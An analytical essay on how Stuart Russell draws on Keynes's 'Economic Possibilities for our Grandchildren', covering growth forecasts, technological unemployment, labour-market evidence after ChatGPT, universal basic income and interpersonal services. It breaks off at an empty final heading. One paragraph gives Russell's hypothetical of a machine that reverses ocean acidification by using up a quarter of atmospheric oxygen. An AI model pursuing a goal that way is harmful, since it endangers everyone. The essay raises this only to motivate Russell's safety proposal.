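# Stuart Russell's use of Keynes's essay on AI, work and human enfeeblement

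## What did Keynes predict, and where does Russell take it up?

The British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), a short essay for general readers, that the richer countries could solve what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years. People would then face the problem of what to do with their freedom. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes up the essay in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a 2021 BBC lecture and in interviews. Russell thinks artificial intelligence (AI) may bring about something like the future Keynes described by doing nearly all the work that people now do for pay. He asks what people would do then, and whether they would stay capable of running their own affairs.

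### The essay of 1930

Keynes first conceived the essay as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's *The 15-Hour Week* (2021). The economist Jörg Bibow's *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later* (2024) traces earlier versions back to 1928, before the Wall Street crash. Keynes published the final version in two parts in the weekly *The Nation & Athenaeum*, on 11 and 18 October 1930. By then Britain was in the Depression, after a decade of high unemployment, and he opens by warning readers not to mistake the slump for a trend. He puts the resulting waste at no more than 7½ per cent of national income, enough to set the country back five or six years.

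Keynes based his optimism on compound growth. He wrote that the average person's standard of living hardly changed from about 2000 BC to 1700, with the best periods at most twice as good as the others. Then capital began to accumulate and inventions multiplied, and living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold despite enormous population growth. He saw no sign of this stopping. American factory output per head had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, and he thought that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort. He predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years.

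Keynes does not state the annual growth rate his forecast implies. If income per person grows at a constant rate $g$, a fourfold rise in a century needs $(1+g)^{100}=4$, or about 1.4 per cent a year. An eightfold rise needs about 2.1 per cent, so his cautious and bold figures differ by only 0.7 of a percentage point a year. He thought it safe to say that technical efficiency was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, but 1 per cent compounds to only 2.7 times in a century. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year (his illustration) would multiply about 7.2 times, a little less than the seven and a half he gives, and some of it would go to equipping a larger population instead of making each person richer. The forecast holds only if efficiency grows faster than 1 per cent a year or capital per head makes up the difference, and neither was a wild assumption in 1930.

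Growth this fast causes what Keynes calls technological unemployment, which is job loss that occurs when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. This definition doesn't imply that new uses for labour will ever run out, and Keynes calls the trouble "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". But he doesn't expect the old working week to return after this phase, because he thinks people will want less work.

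To explain why people would work less when they could keep working and buy more, Keynes divides needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have. Satisfying relative needs makes them feel superior to their neighbours, and Keynes concedes that these needs may be insatiable. He thinks that once people have met their absolute needs, they will prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer. His forecast assumes that there will be no important wars and no important increase in population.

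If all this happens, humanity loses what Keynes calls its traditional purpose and faces its "permanent problem", which is how to use freedom from economic worry "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He is much less cheerful about this than about growth. He looks on the change of habits "with dread" and suggests that society may have a sort of general nervous breakdown. His evidence is thin. He cites the unhappiness of well-to-do wives with nothing they need to do, and the failure, as he saw it, of most of the idle rich to make anything of their leisure. He calls the rich an advance guard, spying out the promised land for everybody else, but he feels sure that others will do better with a little practice.

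Keynes writes that for many ages people will need some work to be content, so society should share the remaining work as widely as possible. He suggests a fifteen-hour week, since three hours a day would be enough for most people. He also expects morals to change, with the love of money for its own sake coming to look like an illness. But he thinks this is at least a hundred years away, because avarice will remain useful until then.

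### How the forecasts have fared

Keynes's income forecast has held up well. Crafts tests it on the United Kingdom, a hard case because British growth has been slower than that of most advanced economies. Even there, real output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, which put Britain inside Keynes's range two decades early. Growth averaged just under 2.1 per cent a year, close to his upper rate. Bibow judges that the United States and Western Europe are on course to match or beat the forecast by 2030. This growth came despite the Second World War, which broke one of Keynes's conditions within a decade of the forecast.

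Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky argued in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, written in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, that the well-off had taken most of thirty years of productivity gains, so most people were not four or five times better off than in 1930. He gives no figures there for the typical household. Crafts reports that consumption per person rose 4.7 times between 1931 and 2011, but this is an average, so it cannot show whether most people gained that much.

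Working hours have fallen much less than income has risen. By Crafts's figures, British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, a drop of 26 per cent. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would come to 780 hours a year, a drop of 69 per cent. Crafts collects several explanations that economists have offered. Higher wages let people afford more time off but also increase the pay they lose by taking it, new goods create new wants, advertising changes tastes, and people spend to keep up with one another. Keynes had noticed the last of these, which falls under his category of relative needs, but set it aside.

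Bibow thinks Keynes did not forecast a fifteen-hour week for 2030, and the text supports him. Keynes dates his claims about living standards and the economic problem to a hundred years ahead, but he introduces the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out work over "many ages to come". He was still wrong to assume that work would become scarce enough to need rationing, since people in rich countries have mostly gone on finding more of it to do.

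Crafts also argues that the weekly figure misses much of the new leisure because it came in retirement. A twenty-year-old man could expect fewer than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Over a lifetime, men's time for leisure and unpaid work at home rose by 58 per cent, and nearly 70 per cent of that gain came after they stopped working. Saving for retirement may be one reason men still work long weeks. For leisure alone, Crafts's central estimate is a rise of 42 per cent, less than the roughly 56 per cent he thinks Keynes would have expected. These figures cover only men, whose work Keynes had in mind, so they leave out the movement of married women into paid jobs.

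Eighty years of rapid growth did not end work, which gives some reason to doubt that machines will. But during those years machines replaced some human abilities, and people could still earn a living from the others. Russell is interested in machines that would replace nearly all human abilities.

### Russell's proposal, and what it leaves open

Most of *Human Compatible* concerns a different danger, that of machines pursuing objectives which people have specified badly. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), an edited interview, Russell gives the example of a machine whose sole objective is to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It might do so by a chemical reaction that used up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, meaning a person's ranking of all possible futures, covering everything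 that matters to them. The machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour, including what people say and what they leave undone. Because it is uncertain, the machine has a reason to ask before it uses up the oxygen. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, because their reaching for the switch is evidence that it was doing something they did not like.

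Suppose this succeeds for what Russell calls general-purpose AI, which can do, or quickly learn to do, any intellectual task at least as well as people. The machines are then safe and can do almost everybody's job. People still need an income and a sense of purpose, and somebody still has to understand how the power stations run, unless people leave that to the machines too. Russell tells the World Economic Forum that AI could let people live as Keynes hoped, free of the struggle for existence, but that this "isn't going to happen automatically". In keeping with this view, he discusses his worry about people losing their competence in the last chapter of his book, "Problem Solved?", after he has set out the remedy.

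### Where Russell uses Keynes

Russell discusses Keynes's essay most fully in chapter 4 of *Human Compatible* (pages 113 to 124). He begins with technological unemployment, using housepainters as an example, then moves on to the permanent problem and to Keynes's "purposive" people, who live for future results. In chapter 10 (pages 254 to 256), Russell turns from Keynes to the novelist E. M. Forster and retells "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story about people who depend on a machine they no longer understand.

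In the book, Russell correctly recognizes that Keynes did not expect the "temporary phase" to end in a return to full employment, a point that is easy to miss. But he doesn't mention that Keynes wanted everyone to keep a small share of the remaining work. Keynes imagined a future of very short hours for everyone, rather than one in which a few people work and the rest do nothing.

Russell next refers to Keynes in his 2021 Reith Lectures, part of the BBC's annual series of radio talks. He was the first computer scientist to give the lectures, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded. The BBC recorded the third of his four lectures, *AI in the economy*, at Edinburgh University and broadcast it on Radio 4 on 15 December 2021. This account of the lecture draws only on the BBC's description and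 a published summary.

BBC Radio 4 describes a lecture on how the economy will adapt as machines do more of the work, with economists' forecasts ranging from happy teamwork between people and AI to the exclusion of most people from the economy. The BBC also asks whether Keynes was correct that "we were born to 'strive'". Keynes wrote in the essay that people have been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", which sounds like something they could unlearn. But he also wrote that evolution shaped human instincts for the economic struggle, so the BBC's wording is loose but not baseless.

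The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'* reports that Russell used an analogy with paintbrushes to defend Keynes's idea of technological unemployment against economists who had dismissed it as a Luddite fantasy. By this account, he accepted that automation makes things cheaper, which creates demand elsewhere (the "wealth effect"), but still expected general-purpose AI to push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment". On inequality, he reportedly knew of no near-term solution except redistribution. The World Socialist Movement calls its summary quick and sketchy, and as a socialist organisation it has an interest in the remark about redistribution, so the outline is probably more reliable than the emphasis.

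In Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a reviewer of the series was unconvinced, calling it historically illiterate to imagine that AI will simply bring mass unemployment or total leisure, because the factory and the car changed what people wanted and how they lived as well as how they did their old jobs. That is a fair warning against crude forecasts, but Keynes had predicted neither outcome, since he expected people to keep working three-hour shifts.

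Three weeks after the broadcast, on 6 January 2022, the World Economic Forum released a long podcast interview with Russell, Radio Davos' *Rise of the machines* (2022). *What is AI?*, which followed in June, draws on the same conversation, often word for word, so the two count as one piece of evidence about his views. EqualAI's later interview, *Dr. Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley)* (2023), also covers the future of work, though the episode's notes don't mention Keynes.

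In the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell extends Keynes's term "technological unemployment". He asks listeners to imagine that everyone on Earth had a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing, and concludes that nobody would keep their job. Keynes meant a lag in finding new uses for labour. In Russell's example, people never find new work, because the twins would take the new jobs too. This is a much stronger claim than Keynes's and needs its own argument.

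Russell also describes the future Keynes wanted in two different ways. Early in the conversation, he suggests that Keynes could be seen as sharing an optimistic view in which people go on working for one another, in jobs that depend on knowing what it is like to be human. Later he says that Keynes's rosy future did not involve such an economy, "just people living happy lives". The essay supports the second reading, since Keynes doesn't mention a new sector of paid personal services. Between the two remarks, the host objects that Keynes wrote before people spent their spare time scrolling through social media, and Russell responds by bringing up "The Machine Stops".

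## Does Russell show that AI will leave most people without paid work?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell admits that he is "by no means qualified to opine" on the future of work, but he suspects the subject is too important to leave entirely to economists. He starts with Aristotle's observation that if shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters no slaves. Russell writes that everyone agrees on the immediate effect, which is that a machine that does a person's work removes that person's job. They disagree about compensation effects, the ways automation raises demand for labour elsewhere, such as through lower prices and higher spending. Optimists expect these effects to make up for the lost jobs, as they did after earlier industrial revolutions. Pessimists think machines will do the new jobs too. When machines took over physical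 labour, people could still sell mental labour, and Russell asks what they will sell once machines do that as well.

Russell borrows an illustration from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which two horses discuss the combustion engine in 1900. One horse expects new jobs to appear, as they did after the wheel and the plough, but most horses became pet food.

### The housepainter's brush

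Russell's main argument about employment uses the width of a paintbrush to stand for the degree of automation. With a brush one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of person-years, so nobody pays for it and there are no housepainters. At a millimetre, a handful of painters decorate the royal palace, and at a centimetre the nobility hire painters too. At ten centimetres, most homeowners can afford to have their houses painted, and thousands of people find jobs as painters. Rollers and spray guns, equivalent to a brush a metre wide, lower the price further, but people want only so much painting, so employment starts to fall. At a hundred metres, one person manages a team of a hundred robots that can paint a house in an hour, and very few painters are left.

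Russell draws this curve without an equation and credits the economist James Bessen with the mathematics. A simple model, which is not in Russell's book, shows what drives it. Suppose painters earn a fixed wage $w$, each of them paints $A$ houses a year, and competition holds the price of a painted house down to its labour cost, $P=w/A$. Suppose also that demand has a price elasticity of $e$, so that a 1 per cent fall in price leads people to order about $e$ per cent more painting. The number of houses painted is then proportional to $A^{e}$. Dividing by $A$ gives the number of painters:

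$$L \propto A^{e-1}$$

If the elasticity $e$ is 1.5, doubling productivity multiplies the number of jobs by about 1.41. If $e$ is 0.5, it multiplies them by about 0.71. For employment to rise and then fall as Russell describes, the elasticity has to start above 1 and drop below it as painting becomes cheap. This happens with a straight-line demand curve. Nobody hires a painter until productivity reaches a threshold $A_0$, where the price falls to the most that anyone will pay. Above that threshold, employment is proportional to $1/A - A_0/A^2$, which peaks at twice the threshold. At a hundred times the threshold, only about 4 per cent of the peak jobs remain.

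Russell thinks that automation can still increase employment in some kinds of work, including graffiti removal, environmental clean-up and housebuilding in poorer countries. He expects that in the long run it will reduce employment in most industries, as it has for elevator operators. His prediction is plausible for any product that people can have enough of.

But a curve for one trade does not show what happens to total employment. In the simple model, everything that customers spend on painting goes to painters. So when $e=0.5$ and productivity doubles, spending on painting falls by 29 per cent, just as painters' jobs do, and customers keep the money they save. If they spend it on things that take as much labour for the money, at the same wage, other employers will hire as many people as the painting trade let go.

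Russell lists spending on other things as a compensation effect, along with the jobs of making the robots and the extra painting people buy when painting gets cheaper. He then writes that economists' attempts to measure these effects have been "generally inconclusive". One of the studies he cites did measure them and found that they more than made up for the job losses.

### The missing sentence

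To support his claim that most industries will end up on the falling side, Russell quotes a newspaper article, *Tech Is Splitting the U.S. Work Force in Two* (Porter, 2019), which reports that jobs had fallen in every industry that adopted productivity-enhancing technology over the last 40 years. He leaves out the article's next sentence, which explains that industries with slower productivity growth "picked up the slack", so total employment did not fall.

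Porter was describing a study by two economists, Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*. They examined 28 industries in 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. Their measure of technological progress was total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not account for. A local boom can look like technological progress, so they estimated each industry's progress from the same industry in other countries. They then followed the effects through the rest of the economy:

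| Where productivity growth affected jobs | Estimated effect over 37 years (log points) |
|---|---:|
| In the industry that became more productive | −8 |
| In industries that buy from it | +13 |
| In industries that supply it | +2 |
| Across the economy, through higher incomes and spending | +11 |
| Total | +18 |

For small changes, a log point is about 1 per cent, and a rise of 18 log points is a little under 20 per cent. By this estimate, the compensation effects were more than three times as large as the direct losses. The study reports average effects, with steep relative declines where productivity grew fastest. This is a weaker finding than a fall in "every single industry".

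Russell's other claim, that automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, has much stronger support. Autor and Salomons estimate that productivity growth cut labour's share of value added by about 10 per cent over the period, and here they found no gains elsewhere to offset the loss. Their data stop in 2007 and their measure combines all technologies, so the results can't show whether AI will be better or worse for workers than earlier machines were.

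### Bank tellers and stagnant wages

People who doubt that technology causes lasting unemployment often cite bank tellers. Schickling (2026), chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, repeated the argument in August 2026, saying that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each branch but also made branches cheaper to run. Russell answers this argument by pointing out that the number of American tellers roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010, while the population grew by 50 per cent and the financial sector by over 400 per cent. Tellers therefore became a third more common in the population but much rarer relative to the size of the industry. Russell concludes that cash machines may not have caused the growth in teller jobs, which is fair, but his figures don't show that the machines destroyed jobs either.

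The fall in teller employment since 2010 supports Russell's view. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that employment has fallen nearly 30 per cent since then, to a little over 340,000. The institute attributes the decline to digital banking and mobile apps, which let customers avoid the branch. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects another 44,700 teller jobs to disappear between 2025 and 2035, a drop of 13 per cent. Tellers are therefore weak evidence for the optimists, because an occupation that survives one technology may not survive the next. But they are only one occupation, and the people who would once have become tellers may be working elsewhere.

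Russell's account of wages follows *The Second Machine Age*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. He writes that American wages and productivity rose together from 1947 to 1973, and that wages then stagnated while productivity roughly doubled. The wage line in his chart covers only workers in goods-producing industries, so it doesn't show what happened to the typical American worker. Autor and Salomons also mention Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers's finding that wages still tend to grow faster when productivity does, which could be true even if other forces were holding wages down.

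Automation is also a poor explanation for a gap that opened in 1973, though it may have widened the gap later. In *Is automation labor-displacing*, a short summary of their study, Autor and Salomons (2018) report that productivity growth did not reduce labour's share of income in the 1970s but increasingly did so afterwards. In any case, people with stagnant wages still have jobs, so this part of Russell's evidence concerns who gains from automation and can't show whether work will run out.

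### The twin who works for nothing

Machines have never been able to do everything, so the historical record cannot settle what would happen if they could. Russell addresses this case with the example of the unpaid twin from his 2022 interview with the World Economic Forum, in which displaced workers have no unautomated jobs to move into. He adds that economists long believed they had a mathematical proof that technological unemployment was impossible, and that the twin example shows the proof must be flawed.

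Russell doesn't say which proof he means. He describes economists' attitude about right. Porter quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu as saying that in the "standard economic canon" the idea that higher productivity could harm labour is "bunkum". Two textbook results come close to a proof. One is that in a competitive market, wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. The other is comparative advantage, which means that you can gain from trading even with someone who is better than you at everything. The twin example doesn't refute either result, because neither implies that anybody could live on the wage.

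Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense to keep the machine writing and pay the person to cook, and an hour of the person's cooking is worth up to 20 reports.

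Now suppose that anyone can rent another machine for £1 an hour. Ten meals then cost £1, so nobody will pay a person more than 20p for an hour spent cooking two. More generally, if a person produces $h_i$ an hour at task $i$, a machine produces $m_i$, and machine time costs $c$ an hour, the most that a person can earn is

$$w_{\max}=c\times\max_i\left(\frac{h_i}{m_i}\right)$$

If the twin costs nothing, $c$ is zero and so is the wage. People can still use comparative advantage to choose a job, but it doesn't ensure that the job pays enough to live on. Russell makes the same point about horses, which lost their jobs when mechanical transport became cheaper than their upkeep. But unlike horses, people can own machines and vote to tax them.

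The twin argument says wages would fall to zero, but this requires an unstated assumption that employers can have as many twins as they like at no cost. One twin per person would only double the workforce. If employers had useful work for more workers than that, they would compete for the twins, and whoever controlled the twins could charge for their time, even if the twins were willing to work for free. Software is nearly free to copy, but running it takes chips and electricity, and robots take materials. Human wages could hold up for a long time if machine time stayed scarce, but they would be at risk if it became very cheap.

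Economists have built more formal models of this contest. Autor and Salomons describe one by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation takes over old tasks while new tasks for people keep appearing, so labour's share of income depends on which happens faster. They contrast it with a 2017 model by Daniel Susskind, in which machines gradually spread across the whole range of tasks, no new work for people appears, and labour ends up impoverished. Russell's twin fits Susskind's model. His definition of general-purpose AI almost guarantees this result for intellectual work, since a machine that can quickly learn any intellectual task can learn the new ones too. It is still uncertain whether anyone will build such machines and how much they will cost per hour.

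Russell claims less in the book than in the interview. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that within a few decades machines will do essentially all *routine* physical and mental labour more cheaply than people. He expects this to push wages below the poverty line for people who can't compete for the skilled jobs that remain. He thinks retraining won't help most of them, because the world may need five or ten million data scientists and robot engineers, while about a billion jobs are at risk. This forecast of very low pay for many people can come true without machines taking every job.

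### Jobs since ChatGPT

Economists have been looking for effects of AI on employment since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms until June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs. After ChatGPT's release, employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks language models are best able to take over.

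Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and were largest where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

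Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. The main rival explanation is interest rates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that exposed jobs cluster in industries that suffer when rates rise, and that advertisements for these jobs began to fall before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the decline to early 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. That is a good answer, but Iscenko and Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel, which is hard to reconcile with beginners being hit especially hard.

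Unemployment figures are also hard to interpret. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used national survey data for June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. They found no spike in unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. These findings can be consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer may take a different job and never be counted as unemployed.

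People who lose their jobs now find it harder to get another. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people there take longer to find new work, not because they leave their jobs any faster. AI can't be the whole reason, since Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural*, attribute about half of the national fall in job-finding since mid-2023 to workers with less exposure. The Dallas Fed notes that workers aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9 per cent of the American labour force, so even a sharp fall among the exposed ones has little effect on total unemployment.

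*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, links employment records in Denmark to surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It found minimal economic effects even though most employers encouraged chatbot use. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the more capable systems that followed.

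By late 2026 there were signs of a wider slowdown in office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who made the estimate warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs thinks large-scale layoffs have only been delayed.

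These findings are consistent with AI making it harder to start a career in some occupations. Work in general doesn't appear to be ending, but we wouldn't expect to see that yet even if Russell were right. His prediction is about machines that can do nearly any job, and these studies cover the first few years of systems that employers were still learning to use.

### Why work might last

Economists who expect work to last can cite the need for demand as well as the historical record. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and longer-lasting. He expects plenty of disruption, with falling wages and costly moves between jobs for the workers affected. But he thinks that people who predict very rapid growth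 together with mass unemployment overlook demand. He asks what all the new output would be for, since somebody has to want it and be able to pay for it.

A mechanism described by the economist William Baumol strengthens this case. Autor and Salomons explain that when technology improves one part of the economy, labour moves into the parts where it improves slowly, as long as the two kinds of output are poor substitutes for each other. Cheap machine-made goods leave people with more to spend on whatever machines do badly, and workers who do those things can earn more without becoming more productive. On this view, automating 90 per cent of tasks could make the remaining 10 per cent very valuable. Predictions of mass unemployment that only count the tasks machines can do leave out this effect.

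The argument works only while something remains that machines do badly or that customers want from a person, and Russell thinks people will keep an advantage in interpersonal services. How many people could make a living that way depends on how much customers have to spend and whether they choose to spend it on human work. The owners of the machines might prefer to buy land or more machines. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because he thinks governments should aim for full employment before they turn to cash payments for people who have lost their work.

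## What would give people purpose if machines did the work?

Like Sperling, Russell would rather see people in caring jobs than living on cash payments, but mainly for the sake of their sense of purpose. In *Misuses of AI*, the fourth chapter of *Human Compatible*, he discusses universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every adult, whether or not they work. Governments could fund it from value-added tax or taxes on income from capital, and people who wanted a higher standard of living could take a job without losing the payment. Russell notes that UBI's supporters range from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, to the Green Party. Some people see it as a kind of paradise, while others see it as an admission of failure because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. Russell thinks the truth is somewhere in between and depends on human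 psychology.

### Striving and enjoying

Russell draws on *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, in which he reads Keynes as distinguishing people who strive, who pursue future goals, from people who enjoy, who take direct pleasure in things. Russell writes that universal basic income (UBI) assumes the great majority are enjoyers. He suggests instead that striving may be part of what makes us human, and that it often can't be separated from enjoyment. He argues that lasting fulfilment comes from having a purpose and achieving it, or at least trying to, usually despite obstacles. To illustrate this, he contrasts climbing Everest with being flown to the top by helicopter.

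The Everest example is a good argument that people need difficulty, but not that they need jobs. Nobody needs the climb done, and many climbers pay a great deal to do it. People still climb the mountain even though a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. Climbing is the sort of thing somebody on a UBI might do with their time. The case for UBI therefore doesn't depend on most people being enjoyers, only on people being able to find goals without an employer to set them. That is still a lot to ask, since a job also provides a timetable, colleagues and somebody who notices when you don't turn up.

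Russell's two types also don't quite match Keynes's. Keynes's "purposive" people care more about the remote results of their actions than about the actions' quality or immediate effects. His example is a man who doesn't love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. Keynes is making fun of people who accumulate money and never spend it. By his definition, climbers are purposive if they climb only to be remembered for it, but not if they love climbing. Russell says people often strive and enjoy themselves at the same time, and Keynes could agree. An amateur pianist, for example, does both when she practises a hard piece because she likes playing it.

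Keynes didn't recommend passive pleasure. He quotes the epitaph of an old charwoman who looks forward to doing nothing for ever, while others fill heaven with music. He says life will be tolerable only for "those who have to do with the singing", and adds, "how few of us can sing!" He expects people to enjoy abundance only if they have kept alive and cultivated "the art of life itself", which seems to take hard work.

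Russell also says Keynes predicted that the instinct to strive would gradually disappear. The essay only partly supports this. Keynes writes more narrowly that people may have to discard their instincts for the economic struggle, and his fifteen-hour week is meant for people who still need some work. He also expects some people to go on chasing wealth blindly unless they find a substitute, though others will no longer feel obliged to applaud them. In Russell's favour, Keynes blames the need for work on "the old Adam", a traditional name for unredeemed human nature, and thinks short shifts may "put off the problem for a great while". Both phrases suggest he hoped people would eventually outgrow this need.

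This leaves a much smaller disagreement than Russell describes. Both men think people need something to do, and neither thinks passive entertainment would be enough. Keynes treats the need for work as a leftover from harder times, which three hours of work a day can satisfy. Russell thinks the need for a purpose may be permanent, and he works out what would follow if most people were better off with something useful to do. The two are closest when Keynes remarks that it will remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it has stopped being reasonable to be so for oneself.

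### Interpersonal services

Russell expects most people to end up working in interpersonal services, which only humans can provide or which customers prefer humans to provide. His examples include psychotherapists, executive coaches, tutors, companions and people who look after children or the elderly. He dislikes the phrase "caring professions" because it makes the recipients sound helpless. He thinks everybody needs help with Keynes's art of life, including help appreciating and creating things such as music, gardens, food, wine and video games.

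Russell acknowledged to the World Economic Forum that Keynes had a different economy in mind. Keynes expected people to do more things for themselves, while in Russell's version they are paid to do things for one another. Russell thinks both futures would need a new kind of education, because schools now train people for economic functions. He mentions the view that schools were designed to staff the late Victorian civil service.

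One difficulty is that many of these jobs pay badly. Russell compares a babysitter, who gets $5 an hour and food from the fridge, with an orthopaedic surgeon, whose pay he puts at $5,000 an hour in the interview. People care more about their children than about their bones, so he attributes the gap to a difference in knowledge. Surgeons can reliably make a patient's life better because they draw on centuries of research into how the body works and how to mend it. Nobody has done the same for childcare.

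Russell therefore proposes a science of improving other people's lives. He admits that calling happiness an engineering discipline sounds odd, but he thinks it has to become one. The field would rest on basic research into how minds work and would train new professionals, such as "life architects" who help people plan the overall shape of their lives. He expects this to take decades and regrets that nobody started long ago. BBC Radio 4 summarises a related proposal in his third Reith Lecture as a call for more investment in the humanities and the arts, leading to higher status and pay for some professions.

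Better knowledge would probably raise pay in some of these jobs, but Russell leaves out how the costs differ. At his prices, a two-hour operation costs $10,000, which would buy 2,000 hours of babysitting, about a full working year. A patient needs the surgeon once, and an insurer or the state often spreads the bill across many people, whereas a child needs care every day. Parents who hire a sitter so they can work can't pay more per hour than they earn, however much the sitter knows about child development, unless several families share the sitter or the government helps. Russell partly recognises this when he explains that executive coaches earn well because their clients are rich people and corporations, a reason unrelated to how much the coaches know.

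The proposed science has a deeper problem. Russell thinks people have an advantage over machines because they share a nervous system and common experiences. But nobody needs training to know what it's like to hit their thumb with a hammer or lose a parent, so nearly everybody has this advantage, and it won't make any one person's services scarce or expensive. Russell relies on science to raise pay, but people can write science down and teach it, and by his own definition, general-purpose AI could learn it quickly. As the science improves, these professions will depend more on customers simply preferring a person.

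### Economists and science fiction writers

In 2019 Russell suggested bringing economists and science fiction writers together to imagine an economy in which machines do nearly everything. He told the World Economic Forum that science fiction contains attractive worlds whose economies don't make sense, while economists don't really invent things. At a Davos dinner in 2015, economists had offered him private unemployment insurance as a remedy. The workshops began in April 2020, online because of the pandemic. In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI*, Russell and Bouée (2020) hoped to avoid a future with a high standard of living in which few people have a role that others value. They compared it to life on a cruise ship where everybody is a passenger. The XPRIZE Foundation organised a short film competition alongside the workshops.

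More than 150 people took part in the workshops, including the novelist Ken Liu and the economist Daron Acemoglu. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) reports that participants split into two camps. One camp welcomed a life of exploration, volunteering and self-improvement, usually paid for by a UBI, but conceded that schools hardly prepare anyone to live it. The other called UBI an admission of failure and wanted an economy of interpersonal services. The article describes the second camp in almost the same words Russell used in his book two years earlier. It doesn't make clear how many participants reached this view on their own, so the workshops provide little independent support for it.

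Three of the six visions from the workshops keep people in paid jobs, by helping them change occupation, making jobs more fulfilling or favouring technology that needs workers. Two others are about sharing wealth and restraining large companies. Only one replaces most work with unpaid activity. In *Positive AI Economic Futures*, Catenacci (2022) summarises the objections to that vision: some people would find a life without work meaningless, others might lose interest in education, and meaningful activities might be as unequally distributed as money is now. One suggested remedy was to make a basic income conditional on, for example, taking part in education. Such an income would no longer be universal in the usual sense, but it would give people some of the structure that a job does.

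Russell returned to the subject in December 2025 in a two-hour podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). According to a summary by Podcasts Distilled (2025), he warned that a world without work could become one of passive consumption, like the film *WALL-E*, unless society finds new roles for people. He advised young people to look for interpersonal careers, since AI will replace workers in jobs where one person is exchangeable for another. In the summary, he also calls UBI an admission of failure, without the "somewhere in between" qualification from his book. He may have hardened his view, but a short summary could easily have left out the qualification.

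### How people fare without work

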